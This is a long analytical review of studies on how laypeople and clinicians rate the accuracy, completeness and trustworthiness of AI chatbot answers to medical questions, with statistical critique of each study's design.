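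The doctors' answers were a weak comparison for the AI. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* points out that doctors tend to contribute to such forums voluntarily, so they were probably trying to be useful rather than to write the best answer they could. One reply to a question about headaches after a brain injury repeats the whole question before recommending a specialist. In experiment 2, participants rated their understanding of the doctors' answers at 3.97, compared with 4.58 and 4.48 for the two kinds of AI answer. Poor writing by the doctors may explain much of the AI's higher ratings.

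Finally, the participants were not patients, and 83 of the 96 were under 50. The experiment can't show whether real patients would be more careful because more is at stake, or less careful because they want reassurance. For the questions about what they would do next, participants were told to imagine that they were asking their own doctor, so their willingness to follow the advice may partly reflect trust in that doctor.

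### Does it help to know who wrote the answer?

Chatbot users know that a machine wrote the reply, but the participants in experiment 2 did not. In experiment 3, Shekar and colleagues told 100 participants at the start that the answers came from a doctor, from AI or from a "doctor assisted by A.I.". They assigned the label at random, so it was often false. A useful label would help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, widening the gap in this table, and not just change the average rating.

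| Label shown | Trust, high-accuracy AI | Trust, low-accuracy AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 4.55 | 4.09 | 0.46 |
| AI | 4.10 | 3.93 | 0.17 |
| Doctor assisted by AI | 4.10 | 4.01 | 0.09 |

The gap between ratings of high-accuracy and low-accuracy answers is largest under the "doctor" label. Ratings of completeness show the same pattern, with gaps of 0.62, 0.31 and 0.23. Shekar and colleagues suggest that a trusted source and an accurate answer reinforce each other. They found that the label significantly affected trust in high-accuracy answers (p = 0.0042) but not in low-accuracy ones (p = 0.49). But they ran those tests separately and report no test of whether the gap itself changed with the label. With only about 33 participants per label, a difference between gaps of 0.46 and 0.17 could easily be chance. If the pattern is real, it is bad for chatbot users, because they see the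 "AI" label, under which the gap is smaller than under "doctor".

Experiment 3 adds some support for a small gap. High-accuracy answers scored above low-accuracy ones on validity, trust and completeness under all three labels, as they had in experiment 2. But both experiments drew on the same 60 AI answers, so recruiting more readers would not rule out other differences between the two sets of answers. If the 30 high-accuracy answers were also better written, for instance, every group of readers would have preferred them.

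The largest experiments on source labels used only correct answers. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 people four short exchanges about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. ChatGPT 3.5 drafted the replies, and a physician edited them and checked their accuracy. Everyone read the same text, but a third believed it came from a physician, a third from AI and a third from both.

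In the first of two studies by Reis and colleagues, participants rated advice labelled "AI" as less reliable than advice labelled "physician" by 0.28 standard deviations, a small effect. The label "human + AI" lowered reliability ratings by about as much, and neither label changed how easy the advice seemed to understand. In the second study, with 1,230 people representative of the UK population, participants were also less willing to follow advice if they thought AI had been involved. However, they were no less curious about the AI tool. When offered a link to the supposed platform, 18.5% of the AI group saved it, compared with 19.3% of the physician group.

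All four replies were accurate, so the AI label made people trust good advice less. The same caution might have protected them from bad advice, but they saw none, so the results don't show whether the label affects how well people tell good advice from bad.

People also seem to give lower ratings whenever AI is mentioned, even when it has no bearing on the advice. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a fictional doctor. The average trust score fell from 3.88 to 3.66 when the description said the doctor used AI for administrative work, and to 3.62, only slightly lower, when it said the doctor used AI for diagnosis.

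### What sounds right

If labels don't help readers tell good answers from bad, readers must rely on the text. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, tested how much readers' judgments depend on whether the advice matches common sense. In July 2025 they showed 1,502 US adults advice from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. In one scenario, a person with chest discomfort asked whether to go to the emergency room. Half the participants read the answer most people would expect, to go immediately. The other half read that a heart attack was unlikely in the circumstances and that the person should manage acid reflux. The researchers wrote both answers to be accurate.

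A second scenario, about diet and cholesterol, worked the same way. Across both, participants rated the credibility of the expected advice 3.46 out of 5 and the surprising advice 3.12. The gap was 0.48 points for chest pain and 0.20 for diet. Ratings varied about as much by source, with 3.53 for the human nurse, 3.21 for ChatGPT and 3.13 for the AI nurse. But the gap between expected and surprising advice did not differ significantly between sources (p = 0.45), so people seem to judge advice from a nurse and a chatbot by the same common-sense test.

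Common sense is a reasonable guide when someone has nothing else to go on, and some of the doubt about the chest-pain advice was probably sensible, because staying at home with a heart attack can be fatal and going to hospital for heartburn only wastes an evening. But the results suggest that lay readers struggle to tell wrong answers from right ones because they go by what sounds right. A reader who does this will catch an error only if it sounds wrong, and will also reject some correct answers because they are surprising. Landrum and colleagues included no inaccurate advice, so they could not measure how often each happens.

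The label can also raise ratings from some readers and lower them from others. Participants who were more sceptical of medicine tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent (a correlation of 0.18), while the correlation for the human nurse was slightly negative and not significant.

### Do warnings help?

Most chatbots carry a brief disclaimer that AI can make mistakes. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared such a disclaimer with fuller warnings in an experiment with 500 people. Four of the five groups read cards about the risks of language models, either in general or specifically for health. For two of these groups, the cards also explained why the models go wrong. All five groups then read the same five health conversations with a chatbot.

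The cards lowered trust in AI health information by 0.45 standard deviations, and the health-specific versions lowered it further. On average, the cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot, although Zhou and colleagues had predicted this effect too. Confidence was higher with the cards than without them among people who already knew more about AI, and lower among people who don't much enjoy analytical thinking.

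Neither outcome shows whether people would rely on the right answers. Zhou and colleagues did not compare readers' reactions to correct and incorrect replies, and someone can be confident about when to trust a chatbot and still be wrong. A warning that applies equally to every answer doesn't indicate which one to doubt, so it is unlikely by itself to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. It might help indirectly by prompting people to check, but testing that would require a different experiment.

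### Newer models

GPT-3 is very old for a language model, but Shekar and colleagues argue that their findings will carry over to newer ones. The best available test of that claim is small. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) put 30 questions from r/AskDocs, a forum where people ask doctors for advice, to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated all 90 answers without knowing which model had written them. They saw the three answers to each question together, which should have made differences easier to notice.

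The physicians' scores differed clearly between the models, with ChatGPT-5 rated highest for accuracy, completeness and appropriate urgency, and lowest for potential harm. The lay raters scored all three models favourably and about equally. This fits the GPT-3 findings, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because the two groups answered different questions. The physicians rated medical qualities, while the laypeople rated trustworthiness, ease of understanding and whether they could act on the advice, so answers that differed in accuracy could still get similar lay scores.

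The answers also contained few outright errors. The physicians reported invented facts in 0.7% of their ratings of Claude's answers and in none for the other two models. The choice was therefore mostly between good answers and better ones, and missing that difference harms a patient much less than missing a dangerous mistake.

Afolabi and colleagues found mixed results when comparing answers from the same model. Laypeople trusted Gemini's answers more when physicians rated them as more accurate, which suggests they could tell better answers from worse ones to some extent. But they found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them as more accurate and complete. Neither result is firm, because the study had only ten lay raters, about 25 years old on average, and 30 questions.

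### Readers with an answer key

In one study, non-experts judged correctness about as well as experts, but the non-experts had a lot of help. In *Medical Misinformation in AI-Assisted Self-Diagnosis*, Zada, Tam and colleagues (2025) used a method they call EvalPrompt. They took 94 questions from the first part of the US medical licensing exam, removed the multiple-choice options and gave the questions to GPT-4. Three non-experts and three experts then labelled each reply correct, partially correct, incorrect or ambiguous.

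All six assessors in the study could see the official answers. One question was what white-cell counts half of a group would have if the group's counts averaged 7,500 and followed a normal distribution. GPT-4 replied "7500/mm³ or less", and the official answer was less than 7,500. Anyone can see that these match without knowing what a white cell is. Patients don't have an official answer to check against, so the study measures how well people compare two texts and provides little evidence of whether they can recognise a wrong answer by themselves.

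Zada and colleagues report "34% agreement between the 2 groups", which is the share of replies (32 of 94) to which all three experts and all three non-experts gave the same label. This is a demanding standard, so the figure does not by itself show a deep split between laypeople and experts. If each assessor independently gave the obvious label 84% of the time, all six would do so for only 0.84⁶ = 35% of replies. The experts also often disagreed among themselves. All three gave the same label to 46 replies, compared with 52 for the non-experts.

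A fairer comparison uses the replies on which each group was unanimous. All three non-experts called 33 replies correct, and all three experts agreed on 29 of them. The groups differed more over errors, with all three non-experts calling 18 replies incorrect but all three experts calling only 7 incorrect. Perhaps the non-experts marked a reply wrong when its wording didn't match the key, while some experts could see that it was partly right.

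The same standard understates GPT-4's accuracy. Zada and colleagues count a reply as correct only if all six assessors called it correct, and 29 of 94 replies (31%) met that standard. Individual assessors called between 39 and 51 replies correct.

### Readers with medical training

If laypeople miss errors because they lack medical knowledge, people with more of it should catch more. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to test this. The study compared replies from ChatGPT 3.5 and a German hospital's drug information centre to 70 questions about medicines that the centre had received in 2023. A "beginner", an "advanced" evaluator and an "expert" checked both sets of replies for factual errors.

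The "beginner" evaluator was a hospital doctor with a year's experience in internal medicine and toxicology, not a layperson. The "advanced" evaluator was a doctor with four years' experience, and the "expert" was a specialist in clinical pharmacology with 23 years' experience.

| Evaluator | Error found in ChatGPT's reply | Error found in the centre's reply |
|---|---|---|
| "Beginner" (1 year) | 45.7% | 5.7% |
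| "Advanced" (4 years) | 32.9% | 7.1% |
| "Expert" (23 years) | 55.7% | 17.1% |

Krichevsky and colleagues say that the detection rates reflected expertise. The expert found the most errors, but the doctor with one year's experience found more of ChatGPT's errors than the doctor with four years'. The three raters also disagreed about which replies contained errors. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, was 0.486, which Krichevsky and colleagues class as insufficient. There was no separate reference standard, so there is no way to tell whether the expert found more real errors or was stricter.

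The three evaluators, who co-authored the paper, also had advantages that ordinary users lack. They saw the two replies side by side, so they could tell that at least one was wrong whenever the two contradicted each other. They also identified ChatGPT's reply almost every time, although it had no label, and may have checked it more closely for mistakes.

Doctors at every level found errors in a third or more of the chatbot's replies, whereas the laypeople in experiment 2 rejected only 13% of low-accuracy answers. The questions and models differ too much for a direct comparison, but the kinds of error make the difference plausible. In one reply, ChatGPT described Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller. Any doctor would notice the mistake, as would a patient who injects the drug every day, but a reader who had never heard of Actrapid would not.

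### When nearly every answer is right

Current models make fewer errors than the ones in most of these studies, which makes lay judgement look better without improving it. If a chatbot gives 95 right answers and 5 wrong ones, a reader who believes them all will judge 95% of them correctly without catching a single error. A study that reported only this percentage would show how accurate the chatbot was, but not whether readers could spot its errors.

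The table compares this reader with three others. The first rejects answers at the rates found in experiment 2, counting a rating of "low accuracy" as a rejection. The second, a careful reader, catches four of the five errors but also rejects ten good answers. The third, a cynic, rejects every answer.

| Reader | Right answers accepted (of 95) | Wrong answers caught (of 5) | Correct verdicts (of 100) |
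|---|---|---|---|
| Believes everything | 95 | 0 | 95 |
| Rates from experiment 2 | 90.3 | 0.7 | 90.9 |
| Careful | 85 | 4 | 89 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The reader who believes everything has the highest share of correct verdicts, and the careful reader has the third highest. This ranking doesn't show which reader is safest, so a study has to report separately how many right answers readers accepted and how many wrong answers they rejected.

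A rejection is also weaker evidence of an error when errors are rarer. Among the 150 GPT-3 answers, about two-thirds of those that a typical reader rejected would have been poor. In this example, the same reader rejects about 5.4 answers, of which only 0.7, or roughly one in eight, are wrong. The reader is no worse at judging, but there are now so many right answers that rejecting even 5% of them by mistake far outnumbers the wrong answers rejected.

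Compared with believing everything, the careful reader's approach prevents four missed errors but adds ten needless rejections, so it is better if a missed error is more than 2.5 times as bad as a needless rejection. For a question about dry skin, a missed error may well not be that much worse. For chest pain, a needless rejection might mean a phone call to a doctor, while a missed error could be fatal.

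## Where do lay and clinical raters disagree about the same answer?

Lay readers accept many answers that clinicians fault, but the two groups contradict each other only if they judged the same quality of the same text. In many studies, they rate different qualities. In *Clinical Performance and Communication Skills of ChatGPT Versus Physicians in Emergency Medicine*, a professor of emergency medicine scored the clinical accuracy of each consultation, while the simulated patients scored how credible and understandable it was. Similarly, in *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), experts rated accuracy, style and precision, while patients rated trust, comprehension and emotional tone. Experts can give an answer 2 for accuracy and patients can give it 5 for comprehension without either group being wrong.

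*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies published between 2023 and early 2025. By its descriptions, patients or other laypeople supplied the ratings or test scores in six. Clinicians also rated the answers in only two of those six, and laypeople scored accuracy in only one. The review focused on communication and excluded studies that measured only diagnostic accuracy, so other lay ratings of accuracy may exist. But they are hard to find, especially for answers to people describing their own symptoms.

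### The inflammatory bowel disease study

Only one study in the review had laypeople score accuracy. It concerned inflammatory bowel disease, a group of lifelong conditions that inflame the gut. Chinese specialists, with help from a few patients, had published a book answering 263 common questions about the disease. In September 2023, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025, *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*) asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, the same questions. When it misread a term, they gave it up to three hints.

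Three specialists and three patients then read both unlabeled answers to every question and scored each answer from 1 to 5. The patients had at least an undergraduate education and had lived with the disease for more than a year, so they knew more about it than most people who ask a chatbot about a new symptom. All six raters used the same definitions. An accurate answer explained the issue "scientifically and impartially", a complete one omitted nothing important, and an empathetic one showed an understanding of the question from the patient's point of view.

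The six raters together scored the doctors' and ChatGPT's answers almost equally on accuracy, at 4.11 and 4.12, but physicians and patients differed. Yan and colleagues don't give separate means for the two groups, but we can calculate the size of each group's difference between the doctors' and ChatGPT's scores from the test statistics. With 263 questions, multiplying a t value by √(2/263), or 0.087, gives the difference in standard deviations. For patients' accuracy ratings, this is 3.3 × 0.087 = 0.29.

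| Quality | Three physicians | Three patients |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | ChatGPT higher by 0.67 | ChatGPT higher by 0.70 |
| Accuracy | Doctors higher by 0.20 | ChatGPT higher by 0.29 |
| Empathy | No clear difference (0.03) | Doctors higher by 0.25 |
| Overall quality | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Both groups rated ChatGPT's answers as much more complete. One group rated them slightly more accurate and the other slightly less. If each group's scores varied about as much as the pooled scores, each difference in accuracy is about a tenth of a point on the five-point scale.

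The physicians' result is less certain than the patients'. Its p-value is 0.02, and Yan and colleagues dismissed a p-value of 0.03 elsewhere in the paper because they had run several tests. By the same standard, the physicians may not have seen a real difference in accuracy. The evidence is stronger for the patients' preference for ChatGPT (p < 0.001) and for the gap between the two groups, which is 0.49 standard deviations, about twice its margin of sampling error. But that margin accounts only for the choice of questions. Each group had three raters, and the researchers did not check how well the raters agreed with one another, so one enthusiastic patient or one strict doctor could account for much of the result.

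Yan and colleagues write that ChatGPT's answers were less empathetic overall, but they report a higher mean empathy score for ChatGPT (4.06) than for the doctors (3.99). Either the means are mislabelled or the conclusion is wrong, and the same mistake may have reversed the patients' result. The review by Richter and colleagues doesn't resolve this, because it reports the study's overall quality scores (3.98 and 3.95) as empathy scores.

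Yan and colleagues suggest that the patients lacked the knowledge to see ChatGPT's errors. For example, ChatGPT misidentified the names of commonly used drugs as the scientific names of mosquitoes, and did not correct the mistake when questioned. Accuracy scores below 3 were also about twice as common for ChatGPT (2.4%) as for the doctors (1.1%). But nobody checked the answers against a separate reference standard, and the three physician raters may have been biased. All three were co-authors of the paper, and two of the six raters said towards the end that they could tell the two styles apart. A physician who recognises a chatbot's style may mark its answer down, as the physicians in Shekar and colleagues' study seem to have done.

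The definition of accuracy may also have contributed. It gave the example of "providing explanations on medication use and dosage", which partly concerns how much an answer covers. Patients who followed this definition could have given ChatGPT higher accuracy scores because its answers covered more. Accuracy and completeness scores were closely correlated (0.76 for ChatGPT's answers), as they would be if raters were partly scoring the same thing twice.

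### Agreeing about the source but not the answer

Laypeople and clinicians often agree on whether a chatbot or a doctor writes better answers. Richter and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues in which clinicians compared ChatGPT's answers to posts on r/AskDocs with doctors' replies there, and preferred ChatGPT's 78.6% of the time. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) showed answers to 65 of the same posts to 1,454 American adults, each of whom read one. Among those told that a doctor had written the reply, ChatGPT's answers averaged 4.19 out of 5 for information quality and the doctors' averaged 3.22. The gap was about as large among those told that a chatbot had written it. The doctors were volunteers writing to strangers, so clinicians and laypeople may both have been reacting to hurried replies.

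Laypeople don't always prefer the chatbot. In a 2025 study of messages from cancer patients, *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages*, a panel of patients rated replies by physicians and a chatbot. Their trust ratings did not differ significantly when the messages asked for general education. When the messages concerned medical decisions, the panel gave one of the two lowest trust ratings to 49% of the chatbot's replies and 7% of the physicians'. Patients and doctors can also both rate AI answers lower. In *Large language model answers medical questions about standard pathology reports* (2024), gastroenterologists rated the AI answers to one of six questions less scientifically adequate than answers written without AI (5.4 against 6.2), and patients found them less satisfying (4.5 against 5.3).

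In other studies, one group sees a difference that the other doesn't. In *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* (2026), young people rated ChatGPT's answers as more relevant and useful than those of health professionals, while health professionals saw no significant difference. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, Vedder, Blank and colleagues (2025) collected 200 questions about weight-loss surgery and had GPT-4o and two specialists answer them. The 189 patients gave GPT-4o 4.5 for completeness and the specialists 3.4, but an independent specialist who didn't know the source found the two similarly complete and accurate. The clinical ratings came from this one specialist, who had also corrected 22 of the 400 answers before the patients saw them, so the patients and the specialist rated slightly different versions of those 22.

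Laypeople and clinicians may agree about which source is better even if laypeople can't spot the bad answers. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from a German website where specialists answer patients, and put them to GPT-4 in August 2023. Sixty-four patients rated answers from both GPT-4 and the website's specialists, and three specialists in the relevant field rated each answer. Both groups of raters judged whether the answer would have helped. The specialist raters also scored how correct it was and said whether it contained potentially harmful advice.

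Patients gave ChatGPT's answers an average of 4.04 for usefulness and those of the website's doctors 2.98. The specialists also rated ChatGPT higher, on both usefulness and correctness, and they flagged harmful advice less often in its answers than in the doctors'. Comparing only average ratings would miss a disagreement about the 16 of ChatGPT's 100 answers that at least one specialist had flagged as potentially harmful. The specialists gave these 16 an average of 3.93 for usefulness, compared with 4.59 for the rest, while the patients' ratings of the two sets did not differ.

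Armbruster and colleagues call this alarming because patients could not recognise the danger. It is the clearest case of a group of real patients missing something that clinicians saw, and wording can't explain the difference because both groups answered the same question. However, the drop in the clinicians' average may come from just one of the three specialists, and the other two may have noticed no more than the patients did. For 15 of the 16 answers, only one specialist had raised a concern. If that specialist scored the answer two points lower and the other two scored it as usual, the average would fall by 0.67, which is almost exactly the observed drop of 0.66.

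### Three models and thirty questions

Afolabi and colleagues tested newer models, having five physicians and ten laypeople rate three chatbots' answers to 30 posts from r/AskDocs. Among other things, the laypeople rated actionability, meaning whether the advice gave clear steps to take.

| Mean score (1 to 5) | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
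| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: appropriate urgency | 3.97 | 3.50 | 3.43 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Laypeople: actionability | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Laypeople: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Laypeople: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |

In the study by Afolabi and colleagues, laypeople noticed differences between the models in actionability and ease of understanding. On actionability, they ranked the models in the same order as the physicians did on accuracy, with a wider gap between best and worst (0.71 points, compared with 0.54). On ease of understanding, they ranked them in the reverse order. These differences roughly cancel out when the two scores are averaged with trust, giving 4.06 for ChatGPT, 3.94 for Claude and 3.89 for Gemini. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the physicians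 distinguished between the models while the laypeople found them all comparably good, but this is true only of the average and of trust, where the best and worst models are 0.15 points apart.

Of the qualities laypeople rated, trustworthiness is the closest to accuracy, but the instructions defined it as whether the answer sounds "reliable and believable", and a wrong answer can sound both. The fact that trust scores were similar across models therefore doesn't prove that laypeople thought the models were equally accurate.

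Afolabi and colleagues examined whether laypeople and physicians favoured the same individual answers, which the models' averages don't show. For each model, they correlated the two groups' average scores across its 30 answers.

| Lay rating and physician rating | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and accuracy | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| Trust and completeness | 0.08 | −0.02 | 0.22 |
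| Trust and logical consistency | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Ease of understanding and accuracy | −0.37 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Ease of understanding and completeness | −0.38 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| Actionability and accuracy | −0.19 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

The negative relationship between accuracy and ease of understanding in ChatGPT's answers is plausible, because an answer that covers more conditions and exceptions is often harder to read. Laypeople's trust in ChatGPT's answers was almost unrelated to accuracy, so this relationship doesn't mean that they preferred wrong answers.

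Lay trust was most strongly related to the physicians' scores for logical consistency, at 0.50 for ChatGPT and 0.45 for Gemini. Readers can check whether an argument is consistent without knowing any medicine, so if laypeople judge by what they can see in the text, their trust should follow this medical score most closely.

All these findings are tentative. The paper reports 45 such correlations, and eight are statistically significant by the usual test, when about two would be expected by chance. None would remain significant after a strict correction for running 45 tests. The correlation of 0.47 between trust and accuracy, which seems to show real lay insight, appears for only one of the three models, Gemini.

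### Why the scores differ

The obvious explanation is that clinicians have more medical knowledge, and some errors can't be caught without it. In the German study, one of ChatGPT's answers was about gallstones, and readers could see the danger in it only if they knew that stones larger than 3 cm are more likely to lead to cancer. Armbruster and colleagues point out that this is in public guidelines, but that no patient could be expected to know it.

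Knowledge can't be the whole explanation, though, because scores don't fall steadily as expertise rises. *When AI speaks like a specialist* (2025) tested ChatGPT-4 on inflammatory bowel disease, and specialists gave answers an average of 4.44 for accuracy, while doctors from outside the field gave 3.96. Some of the answers were by humans, so the specialists' higher scores didn't come from a preference for AI. Perhaps they recognised correct statements that the other doctors doubted. Knowledge helps a rater accept a surprising truth as well as reject a plausible error, so a lack of it can raise or lower a layperson's scores.

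Raters can also understand a word like "correct" differently. The six experts in *Evaluation of the accuracy of ChatGPT in answering asthma-related questions* (2025) scored each answer twice, once as asthma specialists and once from a layperson's point of view. As specialists, they mostly called the answers correct but insufficient, or a mixture of correct and incorrect. From the layperson's point of view, they called the answers "totally correct" 55% of the time. They had the same knowledge both times, so the difference came from the standard they applied. No laypeople took part, and some might have been stricter than the experts imagined.

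Laypeople and physicians may also mean different things by empathy. Ruben and colleagues cite research showing that laypeople tend to define a doctor's empathy by the quality of the relationship, while physicians pay more attention to their own emotional experience. If the patients in the bowel disease study did see a difference in empathy that the physicians missed, the two groups may have been judging different things.

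Disagreements about accuracy are harder to explain by raters using the word differently, because patients appear to separate accuracy from clarity when asked about both. *Patients' perception towards large language models in otorhinolaryngology, head and neck surgery* (2026) surveyed patients at one hospital, who gave chatbots' health answers a median of 5 for comprehensibility and 4 for medical accuracy. This suggests that patients know a clear answer can be wrong. It doesn't show whether they can recognize a wrong answer, because they were rating chatbots in general.

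Sometimes ratings vary too little to show whether the groups agree. In *Exploring ChatGPT effectiveness in addressing direct patient queries on colorectal cancer screening* (2025), ten patients judged the answers trustworthy in 100% of cases and complete in 97.5%, while experts gave them 4.1 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.2 for completeness. When every answer gets the top mark, the ratings can't identify the worst one, even if patients privately doubted it. Researchers call this a ceiling effect. It probably matters less in Afolabi and colleagues' study, where lay trust scores averaged just under 4, leaving room for better answers to score higher.

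*Development and Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot* (Baur, Ansorg and colleagues, 2025) collected accuracy ratings from both lay and clinical raters but did not report them separately. The chatbot used GPT-4o to answer questions about bones and joints from a library of approved documents. Doctors, medical students and ten people with no medical background scored its accuracy on the same 12 questions. The average score was 4.55, and 93% of scores were 4 or 5. Any difference between the groups is unknown, but with scores this high it is unlikely to have been large.

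The last explanation is noise. In Afolabi and colleagues' study, the reliability of the average scores was 0.49 for the five physicians and 0.50 for the ten laypeople, where 1 would mean that a new panel of the same size would put the answers in exactly the same order. Unreliable scores weaken any correlation between two groups. The correlation that researchers can expect to observe is the true one multiplied by the square root of the two reliabilities. Here that is √(0.49 × 0.50) = 0.49, so even if laypeople and physicians agreed perfectly underneath, the observed correlation would be only about 0.5. The 0.47 for trust and accuracy in Gemini's answers is therefore close to the highest value that could be expected, although the 0.03 for ChatGPT is still very low. (The reliabilities are for all three models together, so the limit for a single model may be different.)

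Individual lay raters are even less consistent than the panel figures suggest. Those figures imply that the reliability of a single rater was about 0.16 for a physician and 0.09 for a layperson. By the standard formula, Afolabi and colleagues would have needed about 47 physicians, or 90 laypeople, for their average ratings to reach a reliability of 0.9. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of chatbots' emotional support, found a wider difference between experts and laypeople. Agreement between pairs of lay raters ranged from 0.08 to 0.27, depending on the quality they were judging, while agreement between two experts was 0.69 and 0.80 on the scales for which it was reported.

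Most panels are far smaller. The Nigerian study, *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, had four clinicians and eight non-clinicians. Some "lay" samples include people with training. In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, a 2026 physiotherapy survey, 37% of participants had a health-related degree.

Random noise in the ratings can hide agreement but is unlikely to produce consistent disagreement. In the German study, about 20 patients rated each answer, so their scores were probably steadier than those of the three specialists, yet they didn't distinguish the 16 flagged answers from the rest. The patients' lack of knowledge explains this better than the alternatives do, at least where the flags were justified. In the bowel disease study, the small number of raters and the loose definition of accuracy are both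 serious alternative explanations for the split over accuracy.

### Whose verdict counts?

A disagreement is a lay error if the clinicians are right and the question is one that medical knowledge can settle, such as whether a drug is safe or how soon someone needs care. Clinicians can disagree with each other, and when one specialist in three objects to an answer, a patient who trusts it agrees with the majority. Researchers who want to count lay errors should therefore start with the answers on which clinicians agree, but none of these studies reports lay ratings separately for those answers.

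Patients are the better judges of other qualities, such as whether an answer is readable, reassuring, or gives steps they can follow. Ruben and colleagues mention a small study in which 17 rheumatology patients found a chatbot's answers about as readable as doctors' answers, while four rheumatologists found them less readable. The answers were meant for patients, so if patients could read them easily, the rheumatologists were wrong about readability, even if they had good reasons for rating the chatbot lower on content.

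Patients can also improve an answer. They helped write 20 of the replies in the book on bowel disease, mostly about psychological difficulties. The six raters scored those replies significantly higher than ChatGPT's (p = 0.006), although the book and ChatGPT scored about the same across all 263 questions. With only 20 questions on one kind of subject, the topic may explain the result as well as the patients' contribution does. But people who live with a disease know worries that a specialist who has never had it may miss.

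Lay and clinical raters can disagree about an answer and both be right. Suppose physicians rate one of ChatGPT-5's answers as accurate and complete, but laypeople say it is hard to follow. The content is sound, but a patient who can't understand it may miss the instruction to go to hospital. The answer only needs plainer wording, but averaging the two scores would make both its content and its clarity look mediocre.

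## What makes an answer seem complete to the person who asked?

Users usually judge an answer complete if it addresses their question, while clinicians look for whether it omits anything needed for safety. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes a chatbot reply that answers the user's question but leaves out something a clinician would consider necessary for safety. A woman who is 34 weeks pregnant writes that her hands and feet itch all over, and asks what she should do. The chatbot replies that itching is common in the third trimester, suggests moisturiser, warm baths and loose clothing, and advises her to consult a provider only if the symptoms are severe.

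She asked what to do, and the reply gives her remedies and a rule for when to call someone, so she could reasonably think it complete. But itchy hands and feet late in pregnancy are a warning sign of cholestasis, a liver condition that can cause stillbirth, and she needs to go to hospital for tests on the baby. A doctor would also have asked whether she had a rash, because cholestasis usually causes itching without one.

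### What satisfied 191 caregivers

In *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots* (2026), Huang, Cecil and colleagues studied which qualities of an answer are associated with reader satisfaction. They surveyed 191 US adults who said they were the main caregiver of a child. They compiled 40 questions about common childhood infections and had experts at Children's Hospital Los Angeles vet the questions. GPT-4o answered each question in four styles: brief, formal, evidence-based and empathetic. Each caregiver read three questions with two answers apiece, for a total of 1,146 evaluations.

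Caregivers rated their satisfaction with each answer from 1 to 5, overall and on eight qualities. These included "comprehensiveness" (the breadth of its coverage), "thoroughness" (its detail and depth) and "usefulness" (how much it helped with the question, for example by suggesting next steps or indicating urgency). Huang and colleagues started with more than 20 qualities from earlier research and dropped those that take medical expertise to judge, such as potential harm. That was sensible for a lay survey, but it left no item on whether the answer omitted something needed for safety.

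Huang and colleagues analysed the scores with a mixed ordinal regression. An ordinal model uses only the order of the five satisfaction levels, without requiring them to be evenly spaced. The model is also "mixed" because it allows for some caregivers scoring more generously than others, and for some questions and answers attracting higher scores.

The regression gives an *odds ratio* for each quality. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose a caregiver has a 40% chance of giving an answer the top score for overall satisfaction, so the odds are 0.4/0.6 = 0.67. The odds ratio for usefulness was 2.53. If the caregiver had scored the answer one point higher on usefulness and the same on the other seven qualities, the odds would be 0.67 × 2.53 = 1.69, which is a 1.69/2.69 = 63% chance. An odds ratio of 1 would leave the chance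 at 40%.

| Quality | Importance before reading | Odds ratio per point (95% interval) | A 40% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Middle | 2.53 (1.95–3.27) | 63% |
| Thoroughness | Middle | 2.15 (1.69–2.73) | 59% |
| Accuracy | Highest | 1.81 (1.38–2.36) | 55% |
| Readability and style | Low | 1.75 (1.43–2.13) | 54% |
| Credibility | Highest | 1.52 (1.19–1.94) | 50% |
| Empathy and warmth | Lowest | 1.48 (1.27–1.72) | 50% |
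| Clarity | Middle | 1.45 (1.14–1.86) | 49% |
| Comprehensiveness | Middle | 1.05 (0.82–1.33) | 41% |

The second column is based on how caregivers rated the importance of each quality before they saw any replies. The scale had five levels, and caregivers could put no more than three qualities on the same level. More than 80% rated accuracy and credibility as high or very high in importance, while nearly half rated empathy as low or very low. Yet satisfaction was more strongly linked to usefulness and thoroughness than to accuracy, and about as strongly linked to empathy as to credibility.

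Caregivers may still be right about what matters to them, despite this mismatch. Airline passengers may care most about safety, but after an uneventful flight their satisfaction depends on legroom. Similarly, caregivers may treat accuracy as a minimum that most of GPT-4o's answers seemed to meet. Every quality had a median score of 4, so the survey provides little evidence of how caregivers react to an answer that looks wrong to them.

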